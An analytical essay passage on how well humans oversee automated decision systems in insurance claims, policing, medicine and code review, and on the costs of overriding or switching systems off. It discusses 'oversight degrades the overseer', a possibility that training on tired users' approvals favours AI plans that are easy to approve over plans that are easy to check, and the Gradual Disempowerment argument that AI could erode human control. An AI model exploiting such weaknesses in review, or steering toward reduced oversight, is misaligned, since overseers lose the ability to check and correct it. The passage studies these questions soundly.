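In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide on coverage. A magistrate judge then required the company to hand over records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after hospital stays (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The records go back to November 2017, before UnitedHealth used nH Predict. She refused to order the release of disciplinary records for all naviHealth employees, and left open whether the tool decides coverage.

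In its *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. As of early October 2026, the court had not decided whether the plaintiffs may sue on behalf of everyone who lost cover in the same way, and no court had ruled on whether the targets led to wrongful denials.

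### Time

The coordinator with 27 patients had 40 during one week. For each patient, she had to gather documents, attend meetings and contact the patient or family. She told Ross and Herman that it was impossible to do all of this properly. Overriding the forecast takes longer than accepting it because somebody has to collect the evidence for a longer stay. A heavy caseload therefore discourages overrides even without a target.

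*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a ProPublica investigation, describes a system called PxDx at the US health insurer Cigna. PxDx compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments that Cigna covers for that diagnosis, and flags mismatches. A company doctor then signs the denials. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which comes to about 100 hours of work.

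The 1.2-second figure is an average over claims that doctors handled in batches, not the time a doctor spent looking at each file. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed off on the denials without opening the files. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Cigna is now fighting a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs allege a similar rate of about one denial a second.

Cigna called ProPublica's reporting biased and incomplete, and describes PxDx as simple sorting software, not AI, that speeds up payment for common and relatively cheap procedures. Cigna argues that nobody goes without care because of the review, since it takes place after treatment, though a patient may still have to pay the bill.

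If a claim plainly lacks a diagnosis that would justify the test, a doctor may have little to judge. But some patients will have a good reason for the test that appears only in their medical records, and a doctor can't find it in a second. The 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that the doctors' right to reject a flag had little effect. It is weaker evidence about the cost of disagreeing, since it doesn't show what would have happened to a doctor who opened the files.

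Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, told Rucker and Armstrong in a 2024 ProPublica article that managers compared doctors' speed on a dashboard and threatened to fire her for working too slowly. She was reviewing cases that nurses had prepared, not PxDx denials, and some of the nurses' work contained errors. Cigna replied that it expects its doctors to review cases thoroughly and independently and doesn't let them rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. This is one person's account, but the risk she describes, of losing a job for reviewing cases carefully, would be the same if software had made the recommendation.

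Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call into a system of that name. They said that early in the war in Gaza the system marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and possible targets for air strikes. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had no added value "apart from being a stamp of approval". According to Abraham's sources, the check often consisted of making sure the target was a man. The Israeli army had approved wide use of the system's lists after checking a sample, in which about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

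The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The army said its procedures require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack complies with international law and army rules.

Twenty seconds is one anonymous officer's estimate of his own work. The other interviews also suggest that checks were brief, but outsiders have no records to test these accounts against. The officer's workload alone doesn't explain the speed. He said he handled dozens of targets a day, and at 20 seconds each, even 100 would have taken only about 33 minutes. The interviewed officers said that their orders didn't require them to examine the underlying intelligence and that superiors constantly pressed them to produce more targets. An officer who insisted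 on a full investigation would have delayed an operation that his commanders wanted to speed up.

### Blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility when it fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

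One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. Much of the public discussion focused on the serious mistakes they made. But years of flying with automation had given them little practice for this situation, and the cockpit gave them confusing information. Elish argues that people assign operators in such cases a share of responsibility out of proportion to their control, though she doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong.

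The danger of becoming a moral crumple zone discourages overrides when people judge a mistake more harshly because the reviewer made it against the system's advice. McLaughlin and Spiess assumed such a penalty in their model of a judge. Researchers have since used mock jurors to test whether the penalty exists in medicine.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults a story about a doctor who receives treatment advice from an AI system. Each participant read one of four versions, in which the AI recommended either standard or non-standard care and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. The patient suffered harm in every version, and participants judged whether the doctor's decision had been reasonable.

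When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar benefit. Accepting the AI's advice therefore gave a doctor some protection when the advice matched ordinary medical practice, and a doctor with a good reason to treat an unusual patient differently would have lost that protection.

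In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (NEJM AI, 2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked more than 1,300 US adults to decide whether a radiologist had met the duty of care to a patient. The patient was suing the radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and, if so, whether the AI had found the problem or missed it too.

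The radiologist made the same error in every version of each case, but participants sided with the patient more often when the AI had correctly flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed. In the brain bleed case, the share siding with the patient rose from about 56% when the radiologist had used no AI to about 73% when the radiologist had disagreed with it. For lung cancer, it rose from about 65% to about 79%. When the AI had also missed the problem, about 50% sided with the patient over the bleed and 64% over the cancer. These shares are not clearly different from the results without AI, so the system's agreement gave the radiologist little protection.

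Some participants also learned how often the AI raises false alarms. In the brain bleed case, this lowered the share who sided with the patient after a correct warning from about 73% to about 49%. It made much less difference in the cancer case. A radiologist's legal risk may therefore depend partly on whether her lawyer can show the jury how many false warnings she had rightly dismissed.

The mock jurors read a short description, whereas a real jury hears experts from both sides and discusses the case before reaching a verdict. The experiments also deal only with harm that has already happened. The NEJM AI study doesn't measure what participants would think of a radiologist who accepted a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for an unnecessary scan or operation. The experiments don't show that real doctors change their decisions because they fear such judgements, but they do support the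 assumption that a wrong override can have worse consequences for a doctor than the same mistake made without AI.

A doctor can reduce this risk by following every warning, but patients then undergo tests they don't need. The trade-off may be different for a reviewer at an insurer. A patient harmed by a wrong denial can sue or complain, whereas a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. The reviewer may care more about her employer's targets than about a jury's opinion, as the accounts from naviHealth suggest.

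### How often people override

Reviewers who face such burdens are likely to override less often, and the few published rates are low. Spain's police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. Officers answer a questionnaire, and an algorithm assigns a risk level, which determines how much protection she receives. Officers may raise that level if they think it is too low. In an external audit, the Eticas Foundation (2022) reported that they kept the automatic result in about 95% of cases. Eticas had no access to the system's internal data, so its figure is less certain than a direct count would be.

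VioGén's design also affects the remaining 5%. Officers can raise the risk level but not lower it, so an officer who thinks the score is too high cannot override it. Raising the level commits the police to more protection, which may take up colleagues' time as well as the officer's own.

The rate was lower still in Poland's job centres. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that advisers changed the category the profiling system assigned in 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170. Lack of time and fear of supervisors' reactions partly explain this, but some advisers also believed that the computer's result was objective. Making overrides easier would not lead those advisers to use them more often.

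The Polish figure may also miss some disagreements. The category depended partly on a person's interview answers, which the adviser entered into the computer. An adviser who wanted a different category could have entered different answers, and the system would have recorded no override. Where managers discouraged open disagreement, this would have been a safer way to help someone than overriding the system.

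Even where the system is often wrong, a low override rate can have causes other than cost. Reviewers may wrongly believe the outputs are right, lack the information to tell, or have no authority to change them, like the naviHealth staff who couldn't approve care for nursing home residents. Auditors therefore can't infer the cost of overriding from the rate alone.

To show that cost is responsible, somebody would have to compare similar cases in which the cost differs but the system doesn't. UnitedHealth's history allows a rough comparison over time. The court in *Lokken* cites a US Senate investigation which found that the insurer's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But UnitedHealth introduced the company, the tool and new procedures together, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from employees' fear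 of missing a target. The change in that target from 3% to 1% is a better test, because the tool was already in use. The records that the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce could show whether coordinators approved fewer extra days after the change, and what happened to those who didn't.

The Home Office could run a cleaner test on IPIC. If it stopped asking a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers to explain their rejections, any lasting difference between the two groups' rejection rates would show how much the requirement deters them. To find out whether the additional rejections were correct, someone who didn't know what the caseworkers had decided would have to review a sample of the cases.

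## Do people notice errors, and do their overrides improve decisions?

Caseworkers would probably reject more recommendations if the Home Office stopped asking them to explain their rejections. Migrants would benefit only if the caseworkers could tell bad recommendations from good ones, and people who check automated systems often can't. In some experiments, participants accepted most of the system's errors. In others, they overrode it so often that the final decisions were worse than the system's own.

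### The hardest part of the job, with less practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained part of the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on people who supervise automatic control systems in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest, including some of the hardest, to the operator. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. But companies usually install the system because it does the job better than the operator, so she has to check work that is better than her own.

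Bainbridge cited research which found that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a process in which almost nothing happens. Skills also fade without use, so an operator with years of experience may be out of practice when the system fails. The problem is then likely to be an unusual one, because the system handles the usual ones. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may require the most spending on training, since their operators get so little practice at work.

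Doctors may lose skills in the same way. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to AI at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop.

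### Following a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag. It can affect people who have kept their skills. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The researchers showed them simulated AI ratings, which the radiologists believed came from a new product. The researchers made the first 10 suggested ratings correct to win the radiologists' trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

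When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 19.8% of the time, and the most experienced 45.5%. The experiment shows that a wrong suggestion can mislead radiologists who could read a similar image correctly. It probably doesn't show how often radiologists go wrong in practice, because users might soon stop trusting a real product that made so many mistakes.

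Warnings and explanations don't reliably stop people from following incorrect AI advice. According to the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians who read chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even when researchers had told them the system was unreliable. In a study reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians who saw predictions from a systematically biased AI were right in 61.7% of cases without an explanation of the prediction and 63.9% with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

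*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI breaking down. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, using an AI's recommendations. Participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had set the recommendations by hand so that nine of the first ten were correct, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten.

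Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. At first they did worse than the AI would have done alone. As the AI got worse, they did better than it, but not as well as participants had done without its help. In the last ten cases, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right whenever they disagreed with the AI. They therefore accepted about 42% of these wrong recommendations, compared with the 50% they would have accepted by choosing at random.

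Half of the participants had to record their own answer before they saw the AI's. Researchers call this cognitive forcing and hoped it would stop the recommendation from shaping participants' first impressions. It didn't improve accuracy overall. In the last ten cases, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The initial answers of those who judged first were about as accurate as before, but many then changed a correct answer to match the AI.

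Schlicker and colleagues' tentative explanation is that participants lost confidence in their own judgement sooner than they lost trust in the AI, perhaps because of the advertised 96%. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

The sample was small and almost half the participants had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. The AI also got worse in the same order for everyone. In the last ten cases the researchers deliberately mismatched the sound and its picture, so they can't tell how much of the final result comes from the mismatch. A doctor at work would know more about the patient but have less time.

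These participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, had no quota to meet, and didn't have to justify rejecting a recommendation. They had little reason to avoid overriding the AI, yet they still accepted many wrong recommendations. A hospital could have the same problem even if it removed every deterrent described in the previous section.

### More work than reviewers can check

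Reviewers have even less chance of noticing errors when AI increases the amount of work they have to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The officer measured output in pull requests, proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts them.

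The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was producing 44 a month, up from 21 before the order. AI had written about 90% of them. The company also had more developers at work, so its total output had more than tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

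The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

These percentages don't show how much the total grew. For every 100 pull requests before the order, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number with a human comment rose from roughly 39 to 65, so people did more substantive reviewing than before. But the number that no human reviewed rose from roughly 11 to 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra demand mostly by approving without comment.

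He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes after they started using AI, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The company may have lost little by reviewing less if the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or if many human reviews had never found anything. However, these measures don't capture security holes, service failures or code that becomes hard to maintain, and some of these problems may not have appeared before the study ended.

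This evidence also comes from one company, which gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a smaller difference in open-source AI projects, using code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with such traces was typically 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. Among "fleet operators", developers who run many AI agents, the review rate fell below 30%. The rate for the same category was only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic coding tools came into use, so AI doesn't explain all of the shortfall.

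In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases. The study involved only four small groups and was about designing better screens, so it can't show which method catches the most errors.

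### Does overseeing erode the ability to oversee?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task by themselves. The paper summarises the argument as "oversight degrades the overseer".

An agent that writes software may ask its user for permission to continue so often that she stops reading the requests closely. The agent also produces plans, intermediate results and explanations faster than anyone can study them. Because the user no longer does the work herself, she loses track of what has been done and, over time, loses the skills she would need to judge it. As the agent becomes more capable, she practises less and is less prepared when it makes a serious mistake.

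Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop that Bainbridge's factories did not have. Developers often train AI systems on how people react to the systems' outputs. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts her approval as a success, training may favour plans that are easy to approve over plans that are easy to check. The next version could then make careful review even harder.

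Their paper is a position paper with no new experiments. Much of its evidence concerns people who think less critically or take shortcuts when they use AI for a task, such as writing an essay or a program. This evidence supports the claim that relying on AI can weaken skills, but it is less relevant to people whose only job is to check, like the insurer's reviewers. Some of the evidence about agents comes from developers' own accounts of boredom and fatigue, and Mitchell and colleagues present the effect on training as a possibility, not an observed result.

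The heart-sound experiment supports only part of the argument. Among participants who judged first, confidence fell over the 40 cases, but unassisted accuracy did not measurably decline. A single session is too short to test for skill decay. The colonoscopy study covers a longer period, but its doctors used AI as an aid in examinations and were not mainly overseeing it. A stronger test would follow reviewers for months and measure how many errors they catch with and without regular practice at the underlying work.

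Mitchell and colleagues also respond to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The second objection is that clearer explanations will solve the problem. They reply that a tired user may not read an explanation, and that it can be wrong. The third is that better training will make AI systems safe enough to need no overseer. They consider this unproven, and point out that users often prefer agreeable and confident answers, so training on those preferences could make errors harder to spot.

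The first objection may be more serious than they acknowledge. People can learn when to distrust a system if they find out which of its outputs were wrong, but many workplaces never tell them.

### Overrides that make decisions worse

Reviewers can accept too many of an AI system's wrong outputs, but they can also reject too many of its correct ones, so a reviewer who catches most errors may still make the overall result worse.

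Suppose reviewers check 1,000 of the insurer's proposals, of which 50 are wrong. They reject 30 of the wrong ones, but also 38 (4%) of the 950 correct ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 58. If 200 of the proposals had been wrong, the same reviewers, rejecting wrong and correct proposals at the same rates, would have corrected 120 and spoiled 32, cutting the number of wrong decisions from 200 to 112. As the AI improves, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to spoil.

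In general, if q is the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject and f the share of correct outputs they reject, overriding reduces the number of errors only if

qh > (1 − q)f

This assumes there are only two possible decisions, so that rejecting a wrong one always produces the right one. The condition concerns only accuracy. The earlier condition, that a check must be worth the effort, also applies.

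*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares people working with AI to either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better, across 106 experiments. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider a small effect. The combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI alone was better than the person alone, but it did better than the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person alone was better.

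Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used an AI with the same accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may be better at recognising when the AI is wrong. People who classified birds with AI corrected far more errors than they introduced, but in the hotel review task, people would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave.

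In more than 95% of the human–AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, the person made the final decision, so the results bear directly on overrides. However, comparing people who use AI with the better of the person or the AI alone is a demanding test, because an organisation doesn't always know beforehand which will do better. People with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. The experiments may also differ from real workplaces, and they were published between January 2020 and June 2023. AI systems have since become much more capable. If people with the final say still lower accuracy on tasks that the AI does better alone, they would now do so on more tasks.

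*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports a similar result outside the laboratory, in bail decisions where judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. It estimates that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events. These results depend partly on statistical estimates, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

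People may also override for reasons that have little to do with errors. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The researchers first asked members of the public to do sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy choose between pairs of these people as job or loan applicants.

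Some of the professionals had no AI help. Others saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those who saw the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these professionals were as likely to follow its recommendations as others were to follow the fair AI's.

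They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their pay depended on how well their chosen applicant had done, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

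The advice still influenced the professionals. They favoured women over men without AI, but favoured men when advised by the generic AI. With the fair AI, the gender difference disappeared, though a bias by nationality remained. The professionals rejected much of the generic AI's advice without removing its discrimination, and they partly overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences.

The experiment's findings are limited because it paid professionals for picking the applicant who had performed best, which gave them no financial reason to avoid discrimination. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, however, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

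### Errors that people do catch

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. An algorithm gives them a risk score based on public records, but a technical fault had caused the system to show some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

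These workers had heard the caller's account, which wasn't factored into the score. This may explain why they did better than the heart-sound participants, who had little to go on besides the recording that the AI had supposedly analysed. The workers also overrode scores despite an administrative hurdle, so a moderate obstacle doesn't always stop people with good grounds to disagree. The study doesn't show that they caught every faulty score or that all their decisions were right.

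Such workers may also have learned from experience how far to trust the score. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used, and finds that most of the experiments gave participants little opportunity to learn, for example because nobody told them whether their decisions had been right. People and AI together tended to do better in the studies that provided this feedback. Explanations of the AI's output were associated with better results when participants also received feedback, and with worse results when they didn't.

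This evidence is tentative because the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in many ways. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes a less encouraging experiment, in which participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even though they worked with the algorithm over several rounds and received an explanation of how it worked.

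Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in an experiment. An insurer may learn that it wrongly denied a claim if the claimant appeals, but it seldom hears about wrongful denials that nobody appeals. A reviewer who gets complaints about her approvals but never about her denials could wrongly conclude that her denials are sound.

### Which overrides deserve protection

An override deserves protection when the reviewer has relevant information that the system lacks. The child-welfare workers had heard the call. A naviHealth coordinator may know that a patient who is forecast to be ready to leave still needs intravenous antibiotics. If her employer makes it too hard for her to act on this knowledge, it loses the main benefit of having her review the forecast.

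However, a reviewer's belief that she knows better doesn't mean her override will improve the decision. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, professionals thought they were better than AI at assessing applicants' "soft" qualities, and the judges who did worse than the algorithm presumably also had reasons for their overrides. An organisation can compare the outcomes of past overrides with what would have happened without them, at least where it can observe both. It can then protect the kinds of override that tend to be right, such as those based on a new medical record, without encouraging all overrides.

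Overrides that lower overall accuracy can still be worth protecting if they prevent severe errors. In the example above, the reviewers corrected 30 wrong decisions and overturned 38 correct ones. They still did more good than harm if each error they corrected would have done at least 1.3 times as much damage as each one they introduced. Ending antibiotics too early can do far more damage than paying for a few unnecessary days in a nursing home. Vaccaro and colleagues' averages can't show whether overrides do more good than harm in such a case, because they measure task performance and not the harm different mistakes cause.

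A person can also limit the damage when an AI fails completely. Suppose an AI for heart sounds is normally right 90% of the time but occasionally fails on every case, and doctors perform as they did in the first and last parts of the experiment. Giving doctors the final say lowers accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points while the AI works, and raises it from zero to 58% while the AI is failing. If all errors are equally harmful, the doctors improve the overall result only if the AI is failing more than about 13% of the time.

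Few hospitals would keep such an unreliable system. If errors during a breakdown are much more harmful than ordinary ones, giving doctors the final say becomes worthwhile at a lower failure rate. But doctors would still miss 42% of those errors, and most doctors might not realise that the system was faulty. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such faults, because they can monitor results across many patients. They could then suspend the system.

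Bainbridge expected people to be least prepared for rare errors. Protecting reviewers from being blamed or missing a target won't help them catch errors they no longer know how to recognise. They also need practice and enough time to look.

There is less reason to make overriding easy when the AI is clearly more accurate, the reviewer has no information the AI lacks, and mistakes do limited harm. Requiring a second opinion before an override may then prevent more errors than it causes. Walter (2023), a policy brief, goes further and argues that organisations should rely on human oversight only where it has been shown to prevent harm in the case at hand. But this cannot have been shown yet for a new system, and the errors that would show that a reviewer is useful may not have happened.

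## What does it cost to stop a whole system, and do organisations do it?

An organisation that can't rely on reviewers to catch an AI's errors can still suspend the whole system. In the first weeks after the AI is introduced, a suspension causes little disruption because the people who used to do the work are still there. A few years later, it may leave the organisation unable to do its work at all.

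### How stopping becomes more expensive

If the insurer's model had failed in its first month, managers could have switched it off in the morning, and the 210 assessors would have decided that day's claims by hand. The cost of stopping then rises in stages, which may overlap:

1. Staff leave. The insurer bought the model to save on wages, so it dismisses assessors or doesn't replace those who resign.
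2. Skills lapse. The remaining staff check proposals and rarely decide a claim from scratch, and the insurer no longer trains new assessors.
3. The insurer rebuilds its procedures and data formats. Hospitals used to send letters and invoices that an assessor could read. They now send coded records that suit the model, and the insurer has retired the software in which assessors recorded their decisions.
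4. Other systems come to depend on the model. The payment system releases money as soon as a claim is approved, and the finance department uses the model's forecasts to decide how much cash to hold. Switching off the model interrupts both.
5. Contracts bind the insurer. It owes the developer a fee for five years whether or not it uses the model, and it has promised large employers a decision on their workers' claims within a day.
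6. Customers expect speed. Claimants who once waited three weeks without complaint now phone after three days.

Each step saves money or improves the service, and no manager has to intend the result. The policy that lets managers switch the model off can stay the same throughout.

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is apparent, other technologies and businesses have adapted to it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge thought nobody could predict a technology's social effects well enough to avoid this, so he advised decision-makers to prefer options that would be cheap to correct if they turned out to be wrong.

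At the insurer, claimants may need months to appeal against a denial, so managers might not discover a pattern of wrong denials until a year after introducing the model. If they dismissed the assessors after six months, they will already have lost the cheap way to stop using it.

The dilemma is less severe where people can foresee the harm or reverse the change. The insurer could have predicted on the first day that it would need assessors if the model failed, whatever the fault. It may also be able to return to an earlier version of the model, which is much cheaper than returning to manual work but won't help if that version has the same fault.

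Skills may start to disappear before an organisation starts using the model. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that firms and workers have less reason to invest in a human skill once they expect AI to take over the task. An insurer that plans to buy a model in two years may stop training assessors today, and the resulting shortage makes the model more necessary.

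### What a stop would cost the insurer

The insurer's 20 reviewers take ten minutes to decide a claim by hand, so they can decide only 960 of the 10,000 claims that arrive each day. The backlog grows by 9,040 claims a day and reaches 45,200 after a working week.

Whether a stop is worthwhile depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a fault makes the model decide 20% of claims wrongly, reviewers catch none of the errors, and each error does 100 units of harm. A stop then prevents 200,000 units of harm a day, if the insurer eventually decides all the waiting claims correctly. Suppose also that each claim still waiting at the end of a day adds 5 units of harm, because somebody goes without money or treatment.

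| Length of stop (working days) | Claims waiting at the end | Total cost of delay | Total harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,040 | 45,200 | 200,000 |
| 5 | 45,200 | 678,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 90,400 | 2,486,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 15 | 135,600 | 5,424,000 | 3,000,000 |

The harm from delay grows faster than the harm avoided, because each day's new claims join those already waiting. A stop of up to seven working days does more good than harm. If engineers need three weeks to repair the model, the insurer would do less harm by leaving it on, even though it gets one claim in five wrong. The table understates the harm from stopping, because the backlog remains when the model is switched back on.

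With 105 people able to decide claims, half the original 210, the insurer could justify a stop of up to 15 days. With all 210, it would have no backlog.

Hiring would come too late. Even if the insurer added ten fully trained assessors every week, it would take 19 weeks to reach the point where it could keep up with new claims, and by then about 448,000 earlier claims would be waiting. The 210 assessors it would then have could decide only 80 more claims a day than arrive, so clearing the backlog would take them more than 20 years.

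Managers may be slower to stop the system than these figures justify, because they hear complaints about delays within days but never learn of many wrong denials.

A partial stop takes much less of the reviewers' time. If the fault affects only one type of claim, and 500 of these arrive each day, the reviewers can decide them by hand in about 83 of their 160 working hours. That leaves 29 seconds for each of the other 9,500 claims, down from 57.6. This weakens the remaining checks, but no backlog builds up.

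### Losing ground to competitors

An insurer that stops may also lose customers to one that doesn't. Suppose two insurers use the same faulty model. Leaving it on costs each of them 12 in complaints and compensation, and switching it off costs 8 because of the backlog. If only one switches it off, customers worth 10 move to the other, so the insurer that stops loses 18 and its rival loses 2.

Each insurer is then better off leaving the model on, whatever the other does. If its rival stops, it loses 2 instead of 8, and if its rival continues, it loses 12 instead of 18. Both therefore leave the model on and lose 12 each, although they would lose only 8 each if both stopped.

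If the fault becomes public and complaints raise the cost of leaving the model on from 12 to 25, each insurer does better to stop even if its rival continues. Competition therefore discourages stops most strongly when outsiders don't know about the fault.

Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could gradually displace people from the economy, culture and government until they lose their influence over all three, without any sudden takeover by AI. As AI systems come to make better and faster decisions, firms that keep strict human oversight would probably fall behind those that hand over control, and might become unable to compete. Even close oversight may not preserve human influence, because AI systems will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow.

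A government could remove the competitive disadvantage by requiring every firm to keep the same oversight. However, Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. They also point out that employers must pay taxes and social security contributions for human workers but have few equivalent costs for AI systems.

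Some critics think that people would lose control in this way only if AI systems disobeyed their owners or a small group used them to take power. If an AI does what its owner wants, the owner can tell it to stop. Company heads and politicians have strong reasons to keep their power, so these critics expect them to notice the danger and agree on limits.

Defenders of the argument reply that people who would all gain from an agreement may still fail to reach one because they disagree about how to divide the gains. Some leaders may also accept wealth and power now in return for losing control later. A ruler can keep formal power after losing real power. The British tax authority, for example, works in the King's name, but he has little say in what it does. Critics answer that English kings didn't lose their power so quietly, since Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I, who was then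 beheaded.

The main objection is weaker for an organisation like the insurer. Its model obeys every order, including an order to shut down, but a manager who shuts it down still has 9,040 undecided claims at the end of the day. Some critics accept that ordinary competition could push organisations to give work to AI systems that aren't safe enough.

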